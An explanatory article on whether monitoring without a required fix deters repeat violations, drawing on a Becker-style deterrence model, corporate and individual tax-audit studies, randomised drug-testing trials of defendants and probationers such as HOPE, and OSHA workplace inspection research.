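# Does monitoring without a required fix stop organisations from offending again?

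## What monitoring without a required fix means

Monitoring is testing, inspecting or auditing someone's conduct and recording the result. Government agencies monitor factories and banks, courts monitor people awaiting trial, large buyers monitor their suppliers, and outside evaluators test AI companies' models. An inspector might, for example, sample the water below a dye factory's discharge pipe and measure more chromium than the law allows. The recorded fault is a *finding*. Correcting the fault, and its cause if known, is *remediation*. In many systems the inspector's job ends with the finding. The report goes into a file or onto a public website, and nobody requires the factory to install a better filter. Will the factory still discharge cleaner water next year?

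If the chromium is still there, the works has committed a *repeat violation*, a further violation by a party already found in violation. Whether inspection prevents this depends on *specific deterrence*, the effect of being inspected or punished on the same party's later conduct. *General deterrence* is the effect on everyone, including the works upstream that has never been inspected, of knowing that an inspector might come. A programme can achieve one without the other. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for tax, where an audit can make the audited person report more income in later years and the existence of audits can make everyone else more honest.

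### Four regimes

With no monitoring, no inspector samples the water, and the dye works learns of its chromium only if it runs its own tests. Under monitoring only, an inspector samples the water, records the result and leaves. Monitoring with sanctions adds a penalty for the violation, such as a fine, a closure or (for a person) a short jail stay, but the works can pay the fine and keep the old filter. Under monitoring with mandated remediation, the works must correct the problem by a set date, and someone checks that it did. An agency can fine the works, order a new filter, or do both. *Enforcement follow-up* covers whatever the authority does after a finding, from a warning letter or a second visit to a fine or an order.

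Required fixes can cost companies far more than sanctions. In fiscal year 2011, US environmental enforcement obliged companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control and pay $168 million in fines, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012). The system would look weak if judged only by its fines. A study of its inspections would measure the effect of inspections backed by orders to invest, so it would not show what monitoring does without a required fix.

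A legal duty to fix faults can also go unenforced. Suppose the law gives the dye works thirty days to fix any fault, but no official returns to check and nothing happens to a works that misses the deadline. That works has the same incentives as one that is only monitored. *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014) describes environmental law in general as "largely nonbinding guidance" without monitoring and enforcement. An organisation's regime therefore depends on what officials do, and two districts with the same law can have different regimes.

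### The deterrence model

The standard account of why enforcement changes behaviour comes from the economist Gary Becker. In the model of Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. If the offence brings an income Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is worth f in money, then the expected utility of offending is

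p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the person's utility function. Raising either p or f lowers this sum, and so lowers the number of offences.

If an organisation cares only about its average costs, the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. For the dye works, the income from the offence (Y) is the price of the filter it did not buy, so it buys the filter only if the filter costs less than p × f.

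To separate monitoring from what follows it, we can split Becker's two quantities further. The works fixes the fault if

cost of the fix < p × (s × F + R)

Here p is the chance of inspection, s is the chance that a finding leads to a sanction, F is the size of the sanction, and R is the loss from publicity (customers who leave, lenders who ask for more interest). The formula assumes that an inspection always finds the fault and that the works knows all four numbers.

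Now suppose the filter costs 150, the fine is 1,000, and the agency triples its inspections, raising p from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Chance of a sanction (s) | Publicity loss (R) | Expected cost of leaving the fault, p = 0.2 | Expected cost, p = 0.6 | Does tripling inspections make the fix worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 300 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 400 | 80 | 240 | Yes |

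When half of all findings lead to the fine, the average finding costs the works 500. Polluting is still cheaper than complying at the lower inspection rate, but not once p passes 0.3. If the fine is in the statute but never imposed, and nobody outside reads the reports, the expected cost stays at zero even if the agency inspects every day. But if a bad report costs the works 400 in lost business, monitoring alone is enough once p passes 0.375, without any fines.

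Suppose the works must buy the filter after a finding, but faces no fine or publicity. Waiting then costs p × 150, which is 90 even at the higher inspection rate, less than the 150 that the filter costs today. A works that minimises cost will therefore wait for the inspector. Mandated remediation repairs the faults that inspectors find, but does little to make anyone repair a fault beforehand. An agency that also wants faults repaired before an inspection needs a sanction or publicity as well as the order.

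Becker also discussed a common belief among people with judicial experience, that the probability of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this is true only for offenders who like risk. If an organisation cares only about the average outcome, tripling the fine deters it exactly as much as tripling the inspections.

Real organisations may be deterred less or more than this account suggests. According to ProMarket, the company pays the fine but managers make the decisions, and companies can adjust managers' pay in ways that weaken or cancel the deterrent effect. Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson (2026), in *Profitable Misconduct*, judge that under-enforcement and insufficient deterrence are common in the corporate world. However, Oei notes in *Does Enforcement Reduce Compliance?* that taxpayers comply more than the standard model would predict from low audit rates. In a meta-analysis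 of 58 studies of corporate crime, *What works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie (2016) compared laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy, each taken alone. Only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect at the company level, and the results were not consistent.

The formula also treats p as something the agency sets, but companies can sometimes set it themselves. From 2004 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited companies with at least $10 million in assets much more often than those just below that threshold, and the gap in audit rates grew from 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, found that companies near the threshold responded by reporting about 5 percent less in assets, which kept them under it and so reduced p. They seem to have been avoiding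 the audits rather than a new disclosure form introduced at the same threshold in 2004, because a second class of companies later had to file the same form and did not bunch below the threshold. The study found no sign that the companies just under the threshold were otherwise more aggressive about tax.

### What monitoring can do without a sanction

The row of zeros in the table is based on the assumption that the managers know about the works' chromium and don't mind. Real managers may not know. If they learn from the inspector's report that a filter has failed, and they would rather obey the law or stop wasting dye, that information alone can be enough to make them fix it.

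Reputation, the R in the formula, matters only if customers, lenders or neighbours can read the report and would act on it. A works may also fear a future sanction. The first finding brings a letter, but the second might bring a fine, and the first report would then be evidence that the managers knew. Some of this fear seems to arise without any calculation. UCLA Anderson Review's *Boo! Does Merely Mentioning an Audit Increase Taxpayer Compliance?* covers research in which firms in Uruguay reacted to the mere mention of an audit more out of fear than from weighing penalties against gains.

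Monitoring can also do harm, again through what people learn from it. A manager who expected a fine of 1,000 and received only a letter now has a lower estimate of s. A manager who hears that the inspector will not be back for five years has a lower estimate of p. As Beer and colleagues note, audits have no such effect in the basic economic model of tax compliance, because it assumes that everyone already knows the audit rate and the penalty. When people are unsure of the odds, an audit can make them either more or less compliant. In laboratory experiments, some subjects cheat more straight after an audit. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after the belief of First World War soldiers that the safest place to hide was the last bomb's crater.

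### Companies after a tax audit

There is evidence of something similar outside the laboratory. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) followed US corporations through IRS records and financial statements, and found that they gradually became more aggressive about tax for a few years after an audit, and then sharply less so.

"Aggressive" here means paying a low effective tax rate. In an early draft of *The Impact of Legal Enforcement*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2012) calculated this rate by adding the tax a company paid to the value of the past losses it had used, then dividing the sum by earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. They estimated how the rate had changed one year after an audit closed, two years after, and so on, by comparing each company with itself before and after that particular audit closed. Slides by DeBacker, Heim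 and colleagues (2013), also titled *The Impact of Legal Enforcement*, give 8 million observations from 1996 to 2009, of which about 250,000 were connected to an audit.

The researchers explain the pattern as strategy. A company does not know whether the IRS has marked it as high risk. Each year without a new audit is a little evidence that the IRS has not, so the company lowers its estimate and pays less tax. But the chance of another audit also grows with the time since the last one, and after some years this outweighs the first effect and companies start paying more again. In the draft, DeBacker and colleagues checked the real audit rate and found that it did rise with time, so the companies had the odds roughly right and were not making the soldiers' mistake.

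A further suggestion is that companies discover during an audit how small the penalties are. I would not lean on this one. → 

The two early versions of the study report conflicting results. In the 2012 draft, companies with larger upward corrections paid more tax afterwards, but in the 2013 slides, upward corrections made companies more aggressive.

A tax audit also involves more than monitoring, because the IRS collects the missing tax and can add a penalty. The study illustrates how learning can leave a company less careful even when there is a sanction. A falling effective tax rate may reflect lawful tax planning as well as evasion.

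Individuals mostly react in the opposite way to companies. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) studied audits that the IRS had assigned at random between 2006 and 2009. They found that people paid substantially more tax in the years after an audit, though the effect faded quickly where no third party reported their income. Sophisticated taxpayers responded less, which may help explain why companies, which have tax departments, react so differently. In *Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?*, Lederman (2018) concludes from field studies that audits generally deter. The few negative effects she discusses occur among taxpayers whom the auditor found compliant. She thinks the deterrence model can explain these effects, because a clean result may lower a person's estimate of both the chance of another audit and the penalty.

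The effect also depends on the kind of audit. Beer and colleagues compared self-employed Americans after face-to-face and postal audits. When the audit began before the next tax return was due, face-to-face audits raised reported tax by an average of 42 percent over two years, while postal audits lowered it by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second. Postal audits that began later in the cycle raised reported tax by 26 percent, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. In a survey they cite, most people who had had a postal audit said they had not been audited.

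### Why inspection records mislead

Comparing the number of violations recorded before and after monitoring is an unreliable way to test whether it works, because monitoring also affects how many violations are recorded. Suppose a region's dye works commit 100 violations a year and inspectors catch a fifth of them, so the records show 20. The agency triples its inspections, and the works respond by cutting their violations to 50. Inspectors now catch three-fifths of those, so recorded violations rise to 30 even though actual violations have halved.

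Comparing inspected organisations with uninspected ones has a different problem, because agencies choose whom to inspect. If they target the worst polluters, inspected plants will look dirtier than the rest even when inspections help. The bias can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. In the simplest comparison in the 2012 draft by DeBacker and colleagues, companies with a past audit had effective tax rates 0.88 to 2.33 percentage points higher than others, which suggested that audits made companies pay more. But when the researchers compared each company with itself, rates were lower after an audit. The apparent benefit arose entirely because large companies pay higher rates and the IRS audits them more often.

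Following the same organisation over time can't show whether monitoring worked either, because better years tend to follow bad ones. Suppose a pump fails at the dye works, chromium levels rise sharply, and an inspector visits as a result. The next year the pump works and the water is cleaner, as it would have been without the visit. Beer and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by looking at audits that began only after the taxpayer had filed the following year's return. Those audits could not have affected that return, so any change in it must have had another cause.

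A *randomised trial* assigns inspections by chance, so the two groups do not differ systematically in other ways. This deals with targeting and unusual years, but not with the counting problem, because the group with more inspections will still have more recorded violations. To solve that, researchers need an outcome they can observe equally well with or without an inspection. Tax paid is one, since companies file returns every year, and emissions are another. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reports that monitoring and enforcement together reduce emissions significantly as well as violations, which is stronger evidence than a drop in violations alone. Where no such measure exists, researchers can collect their own, as they did in a trial of pollution inspections in Gujarat, India.

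## Drug testing of defendants and probationers

The best experimental evidence on monitoring itself comes from drug testing, though it concerns individuals and not organisations. American courts order many people to give urine samples while they await trial or serve a sentence in the community. Several times since the 1980s, researchers have randomly assigned such people to more or less testing. They could measure results without relying on the tests, because courts record missed hearings and police record arrests whether or not the person was giving samples. This avoids much of the counting problem in studies of inspections.

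In drug testing, the finding is a positive test, the sanction is a few days in jail, and the nearest equivalent of remediation is drug treatment. The trials measured drug use, violations of supervision rules and new crime, and a programme can change one of these without changing the others. Researchers usually judge drug use by how many tests come back positive, and new crime, or *recidivism*, by new arrests. A person can break supervision rules without committing a crime, for example by skipping a test. A court may respond with *revocation*, which ends the person's release and can send them to jail or prison.

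### Testing before trial

In the late 1980s two Arizona counties, Pima and Maricopa, began regularly testing people awaiting trial on felony charges, in the hope that defendants who expected a test would take fewer drugs, and so commit fewer crimes and miss fewer hearings. Gottfredson, Britt and Goldkamp (1990), in *Evaluation of Arizona Pretrial Services Drug Testing Programs*, studied defendants who had tested positive after their arrest. One group had to come back for regular tests, with penalties for failing them, and a comparison group did not. Booking numbers were used in place of random assignment. In Maricopa, for instance, defendants with odd numbers were assigned to regular testing and those with even numbers to the comparison group. The researchers ran the comparison twice in each county.

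| Sample | People (tested / comparison) | Rearrested | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima, first | 153 / 78 | 4% / 12% | 10% / 15% |
| Pima, second | 72 / 64 | no data | 14% / 11% |
| Maricopa, first | 118 / 116 | 25% / 24% | 30% / 38% |
| Maricopa, second | 425 / 465 | 45% / 37% | 35% / 27% |

Only the second Maricopa sample showed statistically significant differences, with tested defendants having more arrests and missing more hearings.

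In the first Pima sample, the tested group was rearrested less often than the comparison group, and the difference came close to significance (p = 0.06). But nine of the 15 arrests were for possessing drugs. Excluding those nine, the rearrest rates were 2 percent in the tested group and 4 percent in the comparison group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Gottfredson and colleagues concluded that monitoring may at best have reduced drug-taking, without much effect on other offences.

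The researchers had also foreseen that testing might backfire. A defendant willing to turn up in court for the original charge may be unwilling or unable to come in twice a week to give a sample, and may abscond instead. The second Maricopa sample fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because the groups were not quite alike. The share who had tested positive at their first court appearance was ten percentage points higher in the tested group. They doubted that this difference could reverse the result, which they called preliminary.

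The first Maricopa sample also had flaws. Twelve percent of the tested group, but nobody in the comparison group, reported earlier treatment for addiction. However, the comparison group had more people who had refused or failed to give a first sample, and they tended to do worse on release. The county also released the whole comparison group on a simple promise to return, although the design called for ordinary supervision, so testing failed to reduce arrests even compared with almost no supervision. All the Arizona samples shrank because prosecutors dropped so many cases (43 percent in Pima, more than 60 percent in Maricopa), and three of the four were too small to detect a modest benefit.

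### What happened after a failed test

Maricopa ordered two drug tests a week for the Arizona defendants, which should have given them a high chance of being caught. ICJIA, a criminal justice agency of the state of Illinois, cites an estimate that one test a week has a 35 percent chance of detecting an instance of drug use, and two tests a week have at least an 80 percent chance. A defendant who failed or skipped a test was supposed to get a spoken warning, then a written warning or a stricter schedule. After three failures in a row, the Maricopa agency was supposed to ask the court to revoke the defendant's release.

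Thirty percent of the first group assigned to testing in Maricopa never took a test, and the researchers could not establish why. Forty-three percent of the group failed or skipped at least four tests in a row, but the agency asked for revocation in only 14 percent of cases. Sixty percent received no sanction, not even a warning.

Pima's staff were about as lenient. More than a quarter of the first tested group had three or more positive tests, and one person had 20. The agency asked the court to review the release of nine people, and police had rearrested three of them anyway.

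In the deterrence formula, the agencies set the chance of detection (p) high but left the chance of a sanction (s) close to zero. With those values, the formula predicts roughly what the researchers observed. A defendant who had failed four tests and heard nothing also had good reason to expect no response to a fifth failure.

Gottfredson and colleagues accepted that stronger sanctions might have worked, but pointed out that both agencies were experienced and had set the sanctions as high as they thought possible for people not yet convicted. Other counties would probably run the programme in a similar way. Stronger sanctions would also have cost more, and testing was already expensive. Pima's programme would have had to save 8,373 jail days a year to pay for itself.

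### The other pretrial trials

Trials in Prince George's County, Maryland, and in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, had similar results. *Measuring the Impact of Drug Testing at the Pretrial Release Stage* (Goldkamp, Jones and colleagues, 1990) found no significant difference in rearrests over 120 days in Prince George's County. In Milwaukee, police rearrested a smaller share of the tested defendants over 90 days, but that difference was not significant either.

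Both sites had drawn up graduated sanctions, which the courts were to enforce. Jones and Goldkamp (1993) report in *Implementing Pretrial Drug-Testing Programs in Two Experimental Sites* that 65 percent of defendants in Prince George's County and 56 percent in Milwaukee had more than five violations of the programme's requirements. The sites had trouble carrying out the tests and enforcing the sanctions. Goldkamp and Jones (1992), in *Pretrial Drug-Testing Experiments in Milwaukee and Prince George's County*, treat such difficulties as findings in themselves because they bear on whether a court can run such a programme at all.

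The largest trial of pretrial drug testing took place in Washington, D.C., in 1984, with 2,000 people. APPR's *Pretrial Drug Testing* (2025), a research summary from a US project on pretrial reform, reports that testing did not improve outcomes there. Random assignment broke down because magistrates departed from the assigned groups and people could opt out of testing by entering drug treatment. If magistrates moved riskier defendants into the tested group, the trial would make testing look less effective than it was. Gottfredson and colleagues, writing closer to the time, cited earlier research on the Washington programme as a sign that testing might deter both drug use and crime, so the interpretation of that evidence has changed.

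A drug test that deters no one can still help a judge decide whom to release, but the findings on this differ by site. Yezer, Trost and Toborg (1988), in *Efficacy of Using Urine-Test Results in Risk Classification of Arrestees*, used data collected alongside the Washington experiment and found that test results consistently improved the classification of defendants by risk. In Arizona, test results added very little to what the agencies already knew from criminal records and interviews, except that a positive cocaine test in Maricopa modestly improved the prediction of rearrest.

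APPR concludes that testing has no clear effect on pretrial outcomes. Its figures for Pima differ slightly from those in the table above because they come from a later paper on the same trials, but its conclusion does not depend on them. APPR also covers two studies without random assignment. One matched tested and untested defendants in four jurisdictions and found almost identical rates of appearing in court (76.9 and 76.8 percent) and of staying free of arrest (76.0 and 75.5 percent). The other covered 160,000 people in the federal courts and found that, among those rated low risk, tested defendants did worse. This may be only because judges are more likely to order tests for people with a long history of drug use.

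Each of these trials had serious faults, and none is conclusive on its own. But the faults do not all bias the results in the same direction, and across five sites, testing did not reliably reduce missed hearings or new crime. The evidence is good enough to rule out a large, dependable benefit from this kind of testing, but not a small one.

### Testing people on probation

Courts can punish probationers more freely than defendants because probationers have already been convicted. In 1992 Maricopa County began an experiment with 630 probationers convicted of drug possession. One group had no tests, one had random monthly tests and one had scheduled biweekly tests. A fourth group went to a drug court, which combined testing with treatment and sanctions.

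Neither the amount of testing nor the drug court had any effect on recidivism. More testing uncovered more *technical violations*, which are breaches of supervision rules that are not themselves crimes. The drug court came closer to mandated remediation than any other programme in these trials, so its failure to reduce recidivism counts against the simple explanation that monitoring fails only because nobody requires a fix. But addiction is much harder to fix than a broken filter, and ordering someone to attend treatment doesn't guarantee that the treatment will work.

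ICJIA found no conclusive evidence that drug testing alone reduces recidivism. It cites a 2006 meta-analysis of four studies, in which Holloway and colleagues found no effect of testing on criminal behaviour.

These results did little to slow the spread of testing. In December 1995, according to Henry and Clark's *Pretrial Drug Testing*, President Bill Clinton directed his attorney general to develop a policy of testing all federal arrestees before their release. He argued that too many drug users were cycling through the courts and prisons without giving up drugs. APPR reports that 68 percent of American pretrial programmes included drug testing by the end of the 1990s, 90 percent in 2009, and 77 percent in the most recent survey it cites.

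### Adding a quick jail stay

An obvious remedy for the weak enforcement in Arizona is to respond to every failed test. Hawaii began doing this in 2004 with the HOPE programme (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). At a warning hearing, the court tells each probationer what will happen after a violation. Probationers then take random tests, at least once a week for the first two months. A violation normally leads to a hearing within 72 hours and a short stay in jail. Those who keep failing get a referral to treatment, so treatment places go to people who can't stop under threat of jail alone.

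A randomised trial of HOPE, which began in 2007, enrolled 493 probationers from among those their officers thought most likely to fail. After a year, police had rearrested 21 percent of the HOPE group and 47 percent of those on ordinary probation, according to *Alternative Models of Instant Drug Testing* (Grommon, Cox and colleagues, 2012). HOPE probationers also had fewer positive tests and missed fewer appointments. The effect was far larger than any in the pretrial trials.

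*HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the same people for 76 months. The HOPE group still had fewer new crimes and fewer revocations, but the gap in new crimes had narrowed, and drug crimes accounted for most of the remaining gap. The difference in property crime was smaller than the researchers had expected. The comparison is slightly biased against HOPE because its probationers spent more time out of prison and so had more opportunity to offend.

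The follow-up also included surveys of probationers and officers about the risk of punishment. Probationers thought punishment for a violation was more likely than their officers did, and the officers also overestimated the risk. Officers said they always referred positive tests to the court, but that some colleagues used discretion over missed appointments and missed tests. Part of HOPE's effect seems to have come from its reputation for punishing violations more consistently than the courts actually did, whereas defendants in Arizona could see that little would happen.

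### Testing with and without the jail stay

HOPE changed the testing and the sanctions together, so its results can't show which mattered. Grommon and colleagues separated the two in a trial with 529 men leaving prison on parole in a large Midwestern county. For six months, the first group took random tests with instant results and went to jail for three days after every positive or missed test. A second group took random tests equally often, but a laboratory returned the results two or three days later. A first violation led to a referral for outpatient treatment, a second to a referral for inpatient treatment, and a third to a review that could end in revocation. The remaining men were on ordinary parole and took a test at their monthly meeting with an officer.

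| | Frequent tests, immediate jail | Frequent tests, delayed consequences | Ordinary parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 281 | 136 | 112 |
| Positive tests as a share of all tests, first 6 months | 11% | 20% | 24% |
| Arrested for a new felony within 6 months | 4% | 13% | 9% |
| Arrested for a new felony within 18 months | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| Entered drug treatment within 6 months | about a third | nearly half | about a third |

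The second and third columns are the most relevant to the question about monitoring. The men with frequent tests and delayed consequences took about eight times as many tests as the men on ordinary parole. Their tests came back positive only slightly less often, and more of them had a new felony arrest. Extra monitoring achieved very little, even with delayed consequences. However, men on ordinary parole knew the date of each test and could stop using drugs beforehand, so their positive rate of 24 percent may understate how much they used.

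Immediate jail clearly reduced drug use, and it also reduced new crime for six months. The average number of days in jail was about the same in all three groups, so these effects did not come from more total punishment. The men who faced immediate sanctions went to jail more often, but for much shorter stays. Becker's formula has no term for delay, and in its simplest version many small punishments deter no better than a few large ones. Grommon and colleagues instead draw on learning theory, in which a consequence changes behaviour most when it is certain and immediate.

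All the men who faced immediate jail reported to one parole office, and both of the other groups reported to another, so some of the difference may come from the offices or their staff. The comparison between frequent testing and ordinary parole doesn't have this problem, because both groups reported to the same office.

The sanctions also reduced offending only while they were in force. After six months, all the men moved to ordinary parole. Over the next year, a further 18 percent of those who had faced immediate jail had their first new felony arrest, compared with 16 percent in each of the other groups.

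### The attempts to repeat HOPE

By January 2015, agencies in 21 states had adopted a programme modelled on or adapted from HOPE. The US Justice Department funded a much larger trial at four sites. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) lists them as Saline County in Arkansas, Essex County in Massachusetts, Clackamas County in Oregon and Tarrant County in Texas. The trial randomly assigned just over 1,500 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation.

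*Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) did not replicate the Hawaiian result. Arrests were largely similar in the two groups, and the only significant reduction was in drug-related arrests at one site. Revocations came sooner under HOPE at two sites and later at one. Because HOPE requires more tests, hearings and warrants, the researchers doubted that it would save money overall. But they thought a court could use it to respond to violations quickly and mildly without putting the public at greater risk.

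O'Connell, Brent and Visher (2016), in *Decide Your Time*, describe a Delaware trial that assigned 400 high-risk probationers either to ordinary probation or to a programme of drug testing with graduated sanctions. The programme was designed to impose sanctions within hours of a violation, faster than in Hawaii. This trial also found no discernible difference between the groups in drug use, probation outcomes or recidivism.

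### Why the results differ

Supporters of swift and certain sanctions can point to the first results from Hawaii and to the parole trial, where men who faced immediate jail did better than men who were tested just as often. They can also explain the pretrial failures, since the sanctions in Arizona were neither swift nor certain, but the four-site trial is much harder for them to explain.

The evaluators rated delivery of HOPE at the four new sites as very good to excellent, and Hawken's own team had provided technical assistance. This counts against the response that the new sites delivered HOPE badly, though programmes are often delivered less well in new places, and some officers bent the rules even in Hawaii. If a programme works only when delivery is better than it was at these four sites, few courts can expect to benefit from it.

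The probationers may also have differed. Hawaii's officers chose people who were already doing badly, and nearly half of the comparison group had a new arrest within a year, which left a lot of room for improvement. O'Connell and colleagues blame a "one-size-fits-all" approach for the failure in Delaware and suggest matching supervision to each person's risks and needs. They may be right, but the trials have not yet shown whom quick sanctions work for. Unless researchers predict in advance who will respond, this kind of explanation can fit almost any pattern of results.

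Others think that treatment matters more than punishment. In Delaware, people who took part in treatment did better on some measures of recidivism, but the trial did not assign treatment at random, and people who attend may already be more determined to change. In the parole trial, the men with delayed consequences entered treatment most often and also had the most arrests. Maricopa's drug court did not reduce recidivism either. These trials recorded whether people entered a programme but little about its quality, so they don't show that good treatment fails. They do suggest that a court can't rely on a referral to prevent reoffending.

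The most sceptical view is that testing mainly produces violations. A person who takes two tests a week has about a hundred chances a year to fail or miss one, and an officer who sees every failure has more reasons to ask for revocation. The evidence for this view is fairly strong. More testing raised technical violations in the Maricopa probation trial, most defendants in Prince George's County and Milwaukee broke the testing rules more than five times, and two of the four HOPE sites had more revocations than ordinary probation did. But this view doesn't explain why revocations fell in Hawaii. Perhaps short jail stays replaced revocations there but were added to them elsewhere.

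### Less drug use without less crime

The trials also differ on whether a fall in drug use reduces other crime. Gottfredson and colleagues set out two theories. In one, drug use causes crime, for example because people steal to pay for drugs, so a programme that reduces drug use should also reduce theft. In the other, drug use and crime both come from the same tendency to break rules, so testing might reduce drug use without changing other behaviour.

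The results fit the second theory better, although they don't establish it. In Pima the whole reduction in rearrests came from possession charges. In Hawaii drug crimes made up most of the long-term difference, and at the four HOPE sites only drug-related arrests fell significantly. The main evidence against that theory comes from the early months of the parole trial, when felony arrests and positive tests fell together. But some of those felony arrests may have been for drugs, and the published comparison does not separate them out.

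Where testing had an effect, it mostly reduced drug use, the behaviour that the tests measured. A court may count this as a success if it wants less drug use, but it should not expect testing to prevent much burglary, even if the share of positive tests falls by half.

### A trial that removes testing

Most of these trials added testing to ordinary supervision. A newer trial, described in Arnold Ventures' *A Study to Test the Effects of Eliminating Drug Testing of People*, removes testing. It is funded from 2023 to 2029 and covers people under supervision in Washington, D.C., Idaho and Brazoria County, Texas. At the start of probation, people without an identified substance use problem are randomly assigned to the usual tests or none. Researchers from Justice System Partners will follow participants for three years. Their main outcome is a new arrest or conviction, and they will also record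 rule violations, self-reported drug use, housing and employment.

Many people under supervision seem to gain nothing from repeated tests. In Maricopa's first tested group, 58 percent never tested positive. In Pima, a defendant with four negative tests in a row had only a 5 percent chance of testing positive next time. Agencies could stop testing such people and spend the money elsewhere if arrests did not rise as a result. A rise would mean that the prospect of a test had been restraining people with no known drug problem, which would be better evidence for deterrence than anything in the trials of pretrial testing.

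A fall in technical violations would be harder to interpret, because people who aren't tested can't fail a test. The trial also removes the usual sanctions for failing a test, so it will measure the combined effect of removing both.

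## Workplace safety inspections with and without penalties

Research on workplace safety follows firms, whereas the drug-testing trials followed individuals. Some of the safety studies compare inspections that led to a fine with inspections that did not. Most of the research concerns the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which has inspected workplaces since 1971. OSHA enforces safety rules directly in 29 states, and the other 21 run their own programmes.

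### What happens after an inspection

About half of OSHA's inspections of manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2012 were *programmed*, meaning that OSHA chose the plant under a plan aimed at dangerous industries. Nearly a third followed a complaint, usually from a worker. According to Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, an inspector who finds a violation issues a citation with a deadline for correcting it, normally 30 days away. The employer must post the citation near the site of the violation and tell OSHA once the violation is corrected. Employers who don't report a correction are the most likely to get a follow-up inspection, but only 4 percent of all inspections were follow-ups. If the inspector returns and finds the violation uncorrected, OSHA can add a penalty for failure to abate.

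The fine depends on how dangerous the violation is. OSHA must fine employers for violations it labels "serious", which made up about 70 percent of those it cited. Most of the others were "other than serious" and often carried no fine. OSHA reduces its fines by up to 60 percent for small firms, and reduces them further for good faith and a clean record. In the sample Mendeloff and colleagues studied, the average fine per violation was about $1,900 in 2012 dollars.

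*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than one percent of the workplaces they cover in 2016. If the yearly chance of inspection is below 0.01 and the fine is $1,900, the expected fine for leaving one fault unfixed is less than $20 a year. The figure is higher in dangerous industries, which get more inspections, but the deterrence formula would still predict that few firms fix faults before an inspection for fear of a fine. After a citation, the expected fine rises because OSHA knows about the fault, has set a deadline for fixing it, and can impose a larger fine if the employer ignores it.

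OSHA therefore combines mandated remediation with sanctions, although it seldom goes back to check.

### Do firms break the same rule again?

Most employers seem to fix the faults that inspectors cite. Of the 942,193 violations that OSHA cited in manufacturing between 1992 and 2012, only about one in 250 was a failure to abate. The true share is probably higher, because inspectors must prove that the fault was never corrected. Two veteran OSHA administrators told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors may cite a "Repeat" violation instead, which doesn't require that proof. Inspectors cited at least one Repeat violation in 15 percent of follow-up inspections, compared with 2 percent of programmed inspections. But follow-ups go largely to firms that failed to report a fix, so 15 percent overstates the problem among firms in general.

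Mendeloff and colleagues followed plants for ten years, whereas OSHA's Repeat category covered only violations within three years of the first (five years from 2008). They examined 23,499 inspections that had found a serious violation of at least one of 91 frequently cited standards, and checked whether later inspections of the same plant cited the same standard. For the median standard, 4.0 percent of later inspections cited it again. But many of the later inspectors were only investigating a single complaint, or had the wrong training, since safety specialists seldom cite health standards. When the researchers counted only programmed inspections by the right kind of inspector, the median rose to 7.6 percent.

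The general rule on guarding machines had the highest rate in the full sample, 17.9 percent. That rule covers many machines, so a plant can put a guard on its saw and then get a second citation for its press. The high rate therefore does not mean that these plants ignored the first citation.

It is hard to judge whether 7.6 percent is low. In an earlier study, a panel of inspectors estimated that an inspection would catch more than 80 percent of machine-guarding violations but only 20 to 50 percent of most others. If inspectors catch one violation in three, a recorded rate of 7.6 percent means that about 23 percent of plants were breaking the rule again. But inspectors read a plant's file before they visit, so they may catch more of the faults they already know about. The study that recorded the 7.6 percent rate also found that standards that had drawn larger fines were cited again more often.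 This is the opposite of what we would expect if fines deterred violations, but inspectors may look harder for the dangerous faults that attract large fines.

The study also has no comparison group of plants that were cited but not required to fix the fault, because OSHA does not issue such citations. It shows that recorded repeat violations are uncommon under OSHA's rules, but it can't show how much of this is due to the required fix.

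### Comparing fined and unfined firms

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies of policies meant to make workplaces safer, chosen from 11,947 candidates published between 1990 and 2013. The Institute for Work & Health, the Toronto research centre that ran the review, reports strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. In the institute's earlier review of the subject, "strong" required consistent findings from at least three high-quality studies, while "moderate" could rest on medium-quality studies.

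The review also found moderate evidence that the first inspection has by far the largest effect on compliance. Mendeloff and colleagues cite research by Gray and Jones that shows the same pattern. Inspectors cited about half as many violations on their second visit to a plant as on their first, and the number did not fall much after that.

A study of Pennsylvania manufacturers shows the contrast between fined and unfined firms most clearly. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury*, linked workers' compensation claims to employment records and inspection results for firms with a single site and more than 10 employees. In the two years after an inspection with a penalty, injuries were on average 19 to 24 percent lower per year. They found no such effect after inspections without a penalty. They also found none in firms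 with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees, even when OSHA fined them.

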